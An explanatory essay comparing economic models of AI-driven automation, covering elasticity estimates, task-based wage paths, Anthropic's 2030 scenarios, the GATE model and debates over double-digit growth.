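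### What the estimates of σ measure

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is a good test case because economists have measured it so often. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The estimates average 0.9, but the paper attributes this high figure to three problems: published results were a biased selection, some studies relied on differences between countries, and some left out the equation for how firms choose their capital. Without these problems the mean is 0.3. In the earlier CES economy, a hundredfold increase in capital would raise output about 7.5-fold with an elasticity of 0.9 but only by about a third with an elasticity of 0.3.

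Other recent estimates are somewhat higher. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, use data on individual plants to estimate σ at 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young. Jones and Tonetti treat all these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the figures also reflect tasks moving to machines.

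Their other argument for a low elasticity is that computers' share of income fell from 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000. But if σ were 0.3 and the set of tasks done by computers had not changed, the share would have fallen much further. Under those assumptions, doubling computing power relative to output would cut the share by 80 percent, and a 17 percent increase would explain the actual fall. Computing power has grown far more than that.

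Firms may have kept giving computers new tasks, as Jones and Tonetti's model implies, or σ may be higher. If computing power per unit of output had risen a thousandfold and the tasks had stayed the same, the fall in the share would imply a σ of about 0.95. The computer data are therefore good evidence for a σ below 1, but choosing between 0.3 and 0.95 also requires measuring which tasks computers took over.

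### Why σ could change

Oberfield and Raval's method shows how σ could change even if no factory became better at replacing workers. When wages rise, each plant uses somewhat more machinery. Customers also switch to plants that already use little labor, because their prices rise less. In the simplest version of the method, the aggregate σ is a weighted average of these two responses, with more weight on the second when plants differ more in how much capital they use.

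Suppose the elasticity is 0.4 within each plant and 3 for customers switching between plants. If switching has a weight of 10 percent, the aggregate σ is 0.66. If a few firms then automate almost everything while their rivals do not, and the weight rises to 30 percent, σ rises to 1.18. In a 2014 version of the paper, Oberfield and Raval also found a substantially higher σ in less developed countries, so σ varies with the structure of an economy.

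A gradual change in σ could go unnoticed for a long time. Growiec and Mućk (2015) generalize the CES function so that σ can vary, for instance with the amount of capital per worker. Suppose σ starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.2 percent whenever capital per worker rises by 1 percent. After a 10 percent increase in capital per worker, σ is 0.51, which no study could distinguish from 0.5. After a 32-fold increase, σ reaches 1, the boundary between two growth regimes.

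The change could also be abrupt. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh consider an economy with ten units of capital, one unit of labor and an elasticity between tasks of only 0.2. As machines learn more tasks, the wage rises from 1 to a peak of 6.8 when they can do about 82 percent. By the time they can do 91 percent, the wage is back to 1 and capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin. The elasticity between tasks doesn't affect the point at which this happens. An economist could measure that elasticity perfectly while machines learned the first 80 percent of tasks, but wages would rise throughout that period and give no warning of the fall.

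AI might also do a worker's job, whereas most machines so far have been tools. Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, studied nine European countries from 1996 to 2020 and separated traditional capital from information and communication technology (ICT) and intellectual property (IP), which includes software. ICT and IP capital together were gross substitutes for labor, while traditional capital was a gross complement. If this is right, an average σ estimated when most capital was buildings and ordinary machinery will be too low for an economy that invests mainly in software and computers. The data end before large language models spread, so they do not show how close a substitute AI will be.

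Firms can also reorganize production to avoid a task that machines do badly. In the 1950s, longshoremen loaded ships with sacks, barrels and crates by hand, and no machine could do this well. Shipping companies then began packing goods into standard containers that a crane could lift. A measurement taken before this change would have greatly understated how easily cranes could replace longshoremen. But ports, ships and trucks all had to change, which took decades.

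In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, whereas Coey expects strong incentives to aim innovation at bottlenecks. If human tasks receive 75 percent of income and automated tasks 25 percent, making people 10 percent more productive at their tasks raises output about three times as much as making machines 10 percent more productive at theirs. Yet teaching and nursing have long been expensive, and inventors have not found a way to make them much cheaper.

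There is some historical evidence that σ is stable. Oberfield and Raval find that it has declined slightly in American manufacturing since the 1970s, even as factories installed robots and computers on a large scale. So extensive automation can occur without pushing σ toward 1. But those factories still needed people, so the evidence does not cover what happens when machines can do the last remaining tasks.

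### Korinek and Suh's wage path

Korinek and Suh provide an example of applying measured parameters all the way to full automation. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 and start from a point where machines do 61 percent of tasks and workers receive 66 percent of income. They then simulate several paths from that point.

In a simulation in which automation continues to take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by roughly 2 percent a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If machines can do every task within five years, wages collapse after about three. In both of these faster cases, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, but wages stay low. In a fourth simulation, machines quickly become able to do many tasks, but a long tail of difficult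 ones remains. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again.

With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and falls by almost two thirds, to 0.5, if automation is complete. This final wage depends on the assumption that one unit of capital does as much as one worker at every task it can perform, and not on the elasticity that economists have estimated thousands of times. Korinek and Suh introduce the assumption as a normalization, or choice of units. It is harmless while only people can do a task, but once machines can do it too, it becomes a claim about how productive they are.

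Trammell and Korinek object that nobody can check such a claim with the macroeconomic data used for calibration, because production functions that imply different wages after full automation can fit those data equally well. In a task model, the data don't show how many machines it will take to replace one worker.

In the earlier economy with three units of capital and one worker, machines do half the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. Output is 3 and the wage is 2.25. These figures don't depend on how good machines would be at the other half of the tasks, because machines don't do them yet. The next table shows what happens when machines can do those tasks too.

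| Machines needed to replace one worker at the newly automated tasks | Wage before | Return on one machine after | Wage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

After full automation, a worker earns as much as the machines that could do the same work. The wage therefore falls by 56 percent in the first row and by 21 percent in the last, even though output, wages and income shares were identical in all three cases before automation. If it took nine machines to replace a worker, firms would gain nothing by using them and the wage would stay at 2.25.

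### Measuring tasks instead of the whole economy

Economists who use task models have a good reply to much of this. In their models, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor follows from more basic facts about which tasks machines can do and at what cost, so it can change when those facts do. This follows Haavelmo's advice to study the mechanism behind an observed relationship as well as the relationship itself.

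*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) offers some support for this approach. Young finds that the productivity of capital and the productivity of labor trade off against each other over time, and suggests that the reallocation of tasks might explain this trade-off. A forecaster who extended the two trends separately would miss the connection.

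The basic facts are also easier to measure than an economy-wide elasticity. National accounts do not show how many machines it takes to replace a lawyer who reviews contracts, but a law firm can find out by giving the same contracts to its staff and to an AI system and comparing the cost and the number of mistakes. Such trials can therefore supply the fact missing from Korinek and Suh's calibration, one task at a time, once AI systems are good enough to try. They provide less information about tasks that no machine can yet attempt.

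Economists can also give a range instead of a single value. In the example, knowing only that it would take between one and nine machines to replace a worker is enough to predict that wages would fall. Korinek and Suh prove more generally that the wage during the transition lies between two limits, whatever the order in which machines learn tasks and for a wide class of saving behavior. The lower limit assumes that the capital stock never grows, and the upper limit assumes that it adjusts immediately whenever automation advances. With their parameters, the limits are as follows.

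| Tasks machines can do | Lowest possible wage | Highest possible wage |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 13.7 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These limits are useful when saving is uncertain, but not when technology is. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, the range is too wide to rule out much. At 100 percent it narrows to a single number, but that number still depends on the assumption that one machine replaces one worker. Upper limits on σ have a similar weakness, because a limit estimated from today's firms may not hold after they reorganize.

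A task model also needs an elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is difficult to measure. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 in their scenarios to 2030, a value that goes back to an estimate of how easily three broad groups of occupations replace one another. Other occupation-based estimates are above 1. Korinek and colleagues apply the same 0.5 to a contract review done by AI and one done by a person. That might be reasonable if people handle the unusual cases, but two routine reviews should be much closer substitutes than two occupations.

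Korinek and colleagues are more cautious with the parameter for how easily displaced office workers and professionals find jobs in other occupations. Data from before AI imply that these workers' search effort is 17 percent as effective outside their own occupational group as within it. Korinek and colleagues use this figure only in their modest scenario and lower it to 8 and 4 percent in the others, partly because many people would be looking for the same jobs at once, and partly because the figure is an average across groups that differ widely. Among unemployed people who find work, 28 percent of sales and office workers leave these occupations, but only 10 percent of managers and professionals do. The adjustment is sensible, but its size is a judgment, since AI has not yet displaced enough workers for anyone to estimate it precisely.

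### Coey's criticisms

In March 2026, Coey questioned whether the parameters in Jones and Tonetti's model are "structural", meaning that they would stay the same as AI improves. Coey thinks the model is reasonable for measuring how automation contributed to past growth. But Jones and Tonetti calibrate it to more than 40 years of data, so it gives little weight to what AI systems have shown in the last three to five years.

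The main drag on growth in Jones and Tonetti's model is the slow growth of labor productivity. Coey criticizes this and proposes adding "digital labor", AI systems that work alongside people and machines on each task and whose numbers grow with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti could answer that their model already allows for this, since a digital worker is just capital that has become good at a human task. The disagreement would then be about speed, because their calibration assumes that machines improve as fast as they have in past decades, whereas a company could copy a capable digital worker as fast as it could obtain chips.

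Coey also questions the assumption that capital and labor are perfect substitutes within each task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a computer can take over a task but cannot make a person better at it. Suppose instead that nurses and AI systems care for patients together, with AI contributing a constant 20 percent of the value. If nurses improve by 0.5 percent a year and the AI by 5 percent, productivity at the task grows by 1.4 percent a year instead of 0.5, which loosens the bottleneck even though nobody has automated nursing.

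Defenders could divide nursing into smaller tasks and count the AI's part, such as keeping records, as automated. This works when the parts are separable, but less well when an AI system guides a surgeon during an operation, because the cut can't be divided into parts that each does alone. Dividing tasks more finely also changes the measured automated share, and probably the elasticity between tasks.

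The parameters for research may be even less stable. Coey suggests that AI could lower β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. It could also raise λ, the returns to research effort, by helping them choose better experiments. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, the ratio λ/β is 1/3, which is what Bloom and coauthors estimated for the whole economy. If AI raised λ to 0.7 and lowered β to 1.3, the ratio would be 0.54. With fully automated research and a capital exponent of one half in production, this change would move the economy from fading growth to explosive growth. Coey says the evidence for such changes is still anecdotal, and admits that suggesting extensions to a model is much easier than building them.

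## Point forecasts, scenarios and what modelers claim for them

Economists who accept the same model can publish very different forecasts, because they have to guess what AI will be able to do, how quickly firms will adopt it and how much it will save them. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu put his guesses into a simple formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel then put different guesses into the same formula and got a forecast ten times as large.

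### One formula with a tenfold gap

The formula estimates how much AI will raise TFP over ten years:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labor share

The exposed share is the fraction of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks that firms would profit from giving to AI. The last two numbers, multiplied together, give the saving on each task. If AI cuts labor costs by 27 percent, and labor accounts for 53.5 percent of a task's value, the task becomes about 14 percent cheaper.

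MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, sets out the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Profitable share of exposed tasks | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

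Aghion and Bunel use a higher figure than Acemoglu for every input. None is more than three times his, but the differences multiply. The exposed share matters most. Had they changed only that input to Acemoglu's figure, their forecast would have been 2.3 percent. Using only his profitable share would have given 3.1 percent, and using only his cost saving 4.6 percent.

These three inputs are judgments about AI, not about how the economy works, and they can go out of date quickly. A task that was not worth automating in 2024 may become profitable to automate once AI costs a tenth as much.

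The formula comes from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978, as 梁 (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, explains for a general audience. *Hulten's theorem* concerns an efficient economy in which one activity becomes slightly more productive. The whole economy's productivity then rises by the size of that improvement times the activity's share of GDP. If accounting makes up 1 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, for example, TFP rises by 0.1 percent. (For an activity that sells to other firms, the correct weight is its total sales divided by GDP.)

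The theorem works because firms in an efficient economy already use each worker and machine where it is most valuable. Moving a few of them after a small improvement therefore adds almost nothing to the direct saving. So an economist can apply the theorem without knowing σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

The tenfold gap between the two forecasts comes mainly from different assumptions about AI. The choice of σ matters less, even for savings as large as Aghion and Bunel's. With their figures, about 17 percent of the economy's costs fall by 40 percent. The formula then gives a gain of 6.8 percent, while a full CES calculation gives 8.2 percent if σ is 0.5 and 11.4 percent if σ is 2.

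### When the changes are large

Hulten's theorem becomes a poor guide when productivity changes tenfold. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites an example from Jones and Tonetti's work, as reported on the blog Marginal Revolution. If tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent.

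The same CES formula that gives the effect of infinite productivity reproduces these figures when σ is 0.2. Other values give very different losses.

| σ between tasks | Tenfold gain in productivity | Tenfold loss in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.3% | −2.3% |
| 0.5 | +0.9% | −8% |
| 0.3 | +0.4% | −39% |
| 0.2 | +0.3% | −68% |

Neely advises companies to ask what will happen to the whole process if an automated step fails, and how long people would need to take over. The takeover time also matters a great deal in the model, because the 68 percent loss assumes that workers and machines stay at their old tasks. If they could move freely, about 6 percent of them would work on the failing tasks instead of 1 percent, and output would fall by only 6 percent. The immediate loss is therefore a reason to keep people who can do the work by hand, but not a forecast of lasting damage.

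### Figures that changed between drafts

Jones and Tonetti marked the January 2026 draft of their paper "Very preliminary — the numbers will change". The headline numbers later changed substantially, but the argument stayed the same.

| | January draft | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' minimum lead over workers in productivity growth | 5 points a year | 3 points a year |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | Essentially all | 87% |
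| Extra income per person by 2060 if past patterns continue | 19% | 13% |
| Date of infinite income if the whole economy automates like the computer industry | Not reported | About 2060 |

In January, they also reported that growth would eventually reach at least 5 percent a year in every scenario they considered. In Jones and Tonetti's March draft, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if past patterns continue. The summary of their February talk gives a figure of around half, which does not necessarily contradict the 87 percent because it refers to all economic growth, not just TFP growth.

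Growth in 2040 in the fast simulation also changed, from close to 10 percent in March to 13 percent in slides Jones was showing by May. Bayesian Investor also gives 13 percent for 2040. The latest version of Jones and Tonetti's paper came out on November 23, 2026, as National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 36050.

Old figures can shape a debate even after their authors revise them. Coey opened a March 11 essay by contrasting AI leaders' expectations with economists' papers "suggesting that output will be 4% higher by 2040", a result from the January draft of one paper. Less than three weeks later, a revised version of that paper included a simulation of nearly 10 percent annual growth in 2040.

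Summaries can also make the work sound more like a forecast than it is. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's essay that growth effects will probably look modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades. This is true of the simulation that continues past patterns, but not of the one where growth reaches 13 percent within 14 years.

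In every draft, Jones and Tonetti argue that automation helps because machines improve faster than people, and that weak links slow the resulting acceleration. This consistency is reassuring about the logic but adds little evidence about the economy, because they assume each time that tasks are complements and that people improve slowly, and the slow acceleration follows largely from those assumptions.

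### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

A *scenario* gives the outcome for stated inputs but not the probability of those inputs. In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the American economy, labeled modest, substantial and extreme.

The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic credits the model to its own Economics team. The author note to a translation of Jones's essay says that he has been a paid Anthropic employee since June 30, on leave from Stanford. Anthropic sells the technology that the paper studies. It could gain by impressing investors with AI's power, or by reassuring the public about jobs, so the direction of any bias is not obvious. Readers can at least check the inputs and change them in an interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

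Each scenario specifies how much work AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates for them. Two more inputs describe frictions in the labor market. The next table shows some of the inputs, as the MIT Stone Center lists them, with results for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
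|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The TFP figures come from a first-order calculation close to Acemoglu's formula. From the modest to the extreme scenario, the affected share rises by a factor of 2.5, use by 3, and the cost saving (in logarithms) by about 2.7, which together make the TFP gain about 20 times as large. Each scenario's result therefore depends heavily on inputs that the model does not explain.

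In the extreme scenario, GDP grows at an annual rate of 15 percent in 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) is unemployed. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while other workers' wages are 34 percent higher. Labor's share of income falls so far that workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, although the economy is nearly a third larger.

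GDP rises by more than TFP mainly because higher returns attract more capital. Ordinary growth accounting implies that the extreme scenario needs at least 40 percent more capital than an economy without AI. If capital is normally worth 2.5 years of output, the extra capital equals about a year's output. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the country would have to build most of this capital in about three years. Investment on that scale would be extraordinary, so there is reason to doubt the date even if AI improves as fast as the scenario assumes.

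Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario. About 10 percent of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario, but this is a share of opinion, not a 10 percent probability of extreme change. Korinek and colleagues also note that the small effects of AI in national data so far are consistent with both lasting modest change and the very beginning of extreme change.

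They also list what the model leaves out:

- catastrophic risks, political responses, business cycles and financial crises
- falls in demand that lead to further job losses
- most differences between workers, including the skills and seniority that people lose when they change occupations
- the difference between computing power and other capital, and households' decisions about saving
- continued improvement in work that machines already did before 2024
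- the value of AI used at home
- rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030

Even in the extreme scenario, automated research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back. The model also omits some of the ways that research and automation speed each other up, so it cannot produce the explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues find. Yet Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. In effect, fast progress in AI is an input to the scenario, but that AI speeds up other research only slightly.

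Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu and Tonetti, read an early draft. In response to two of their comments, the model was revised to let AI raise the return on capital and to let wages diverge between cognitive workers and everyone else. Anthropic also published criticisms that remain unresolved. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. Because the reviewers disagreed about the direction of the error, their comments widen the range of plausible results without shifting its center.

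### GATE and its review

The research group Epoch AI built a model called GATE that explains some of what Anthropic's scenarios take as inputs. In GATE, investment in computing power improves AI's abilities, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output from those tasks leads to further investment.

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the GATE model and praised it for separating hardware from software. Better hardware helps only when someone buys it. A company with 100 chips that adds 20 new ones, each twice as fast, raises its capacity from 100 to 140. If its engineers instead double the efficiency of its software, capacity rises to 200 with no new chips. Golub had not seen an earlier economic model that captured this difference. He also approved of GATE's attention to physical limits and to tasks that still need people.

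Golub's main concern was that the model fixes ρ, the parameter that controls how well people and AI complement each other. An AI system that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable, but a better system might later supervise or replace them. Golub thought that letting ρ change could alter the model's predictions about the pace of automation and its economic effects.

GATE also has an imaginary planner who chooses how much to invest on behalf of society as a whole. Real companies do not receive all the benefits of their research or bear all the harm their AI might cause. They may invest less than the planner or, in a race for a monopoly, more. GATE's results are best read as the path a planner would choose under the model's assumptions, not as a forecast of what companies will do. Golub recommended publication anyway, because exact equations give economists "a starting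 point to argue about".

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

A textbook model easily produces growth above 10 percent. In the fully automated economy of the Coefficient Giving note, where a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, growth reaches 10 percent once people invest 30 percent of their output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that nothing in growth theory rules this out. They nevertheless consider it extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, because they think it requires five assumptions to hold together:

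1. Automation is fast and spreads throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI does not cause cyberattacks or failures that destroy a great deal of value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted has already begun, and point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

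Assumption 2 matters because GDP growth is an average weighted by spending. Suppose output grows by 30 percent a year in the automated part of the economy and by 2 percent elsewhere. If people spend half their money on automated goods, GDP grows by 16 percent. If those goods become so cheap that they account for only a tenth of spending, GDP grows by less than 5 percent, even though automated output is still growing by 30 percent.

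Investment can make as much difference. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* describes a model by University of Pennsylvania economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde. Annual growth in the model is 11.7 or 2.2 percent, depending on how saving responds to automation. Output would double in a little over six years at the higher rate and in about 32 years at the lower one.

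Moll and Imas are right that a dramatic result that depends on several assumptions is less likely than any one of them seems alone. If each of the five assumptions had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But the chances are not independent, because AI good enough to automate research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. The fifth assumption also may not always be necessary, since the fully automated economy above grows by 10 percent a year with no improvement in technology.

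Moll and Imas suggest starting from how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Doubling income in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent. This is a useful check on casual talk about double-digit growth, though a tenfold increase may seem implausible mostly because nobody has lived through one.

They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline and write that "we are not making a forecast". Yet they come close to forecasting when they call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely and bet money that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win the bet even if growth reached 14 percent, so it would not test their main claim.

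### The case for much faster growth

Many people who work in AI expect growth well above that baseline. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, who suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested 30 percent or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, gives unusually specific reasons for disagreeing with Jones and Tonetti:

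- About a decade ago, AI moved from systems built for one task to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect.
- The length of tasks that AI can complete has been growing rapidly in measurements by the evaluator METR, and other benchmarks show a similar pattern. Bayesian Investor expects the same pattern in physical work.
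- Robots should be able to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Their software already learns well enough and mainly needs more data and computing power, while the remaining hardware problems are relatively ordinary engineering.
- Weak links will remain after that, but most will be things like energy, not human labor.

Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people even at the tasks that Jones and Tonetti think may need people for decades, or at least at the ones growth depends on.

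This disagreement is mostly about inputs. Bayesian Investor thinks that Jones's model would produce similarly fast growth if automation came earlier, and that the arrival date of capable robots explains nearly all of the difference. The reply about old data is persuasive, since a trend that ends in 2023 cannot show what later systems do. The extension to physical work is less persuasive, because success on long computer tasks is only indirect evidence about rewiring a house, and factories would still need time to build the robots in large numbers.

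Even full automation does not guarantee 30 percent growth. In the textbook economy, where 5 percent of capital wears out each year, people who invested half of their output would need each unit of capital to produce 0.7 units of output a year, instead of 0.5, to grow that fast. Better technology could raise output that much, perhaps through the feedback between research fields that Davidson and colleagues describe, but their simulation assumes that software research is already automated, so it gives no date.

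### What the modelers say their models are for

The modelers describe these uses:

- **Comparing assumptions.** Korinek and colleagues want to "make the consequences of different assumptions comparable".
- **Working out what a belief about AI implies.** Anthropic calls its explorer "a tool for thinking about what different technological developments would imply".
- **Choosing what to study.** Aghion and colleagues write that they "speculate", and that their main goal is to "help shape an agenda for future research".
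- **Finding signposts.** Jones says that economics offers some useful ones, although nobody knows what automating intelligence will ultimately do.
- **Finding out what a prediction requires.** Moll and Imas aim to set out the assumptions that double-digit growth depends on.

They also warn against using the models to predict these things:

- **The most likely future.** Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios "are not predictions".
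- **The economy after 2030, or the effects of advanced robots.** Korinek and colleagues leave both out.
- **The most that automated research could add to growth.** Korinek and colleagues consider their estimate of its effect "likely a lower bound".
- **What happens to individual workers.** Anthropic reports reviewers' objection that the model gives only a very coarse picture of the costs of losing a job, and agrees that many of their criticisms identify real limitations.
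- **Exact figures for future growth.** Jones and Tonetti call their simulation results "inherently speculative", and Jones expects his own view to prove wrong in many respects.
- **The distant future.** Moll and Imas say that they are not arguing about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.
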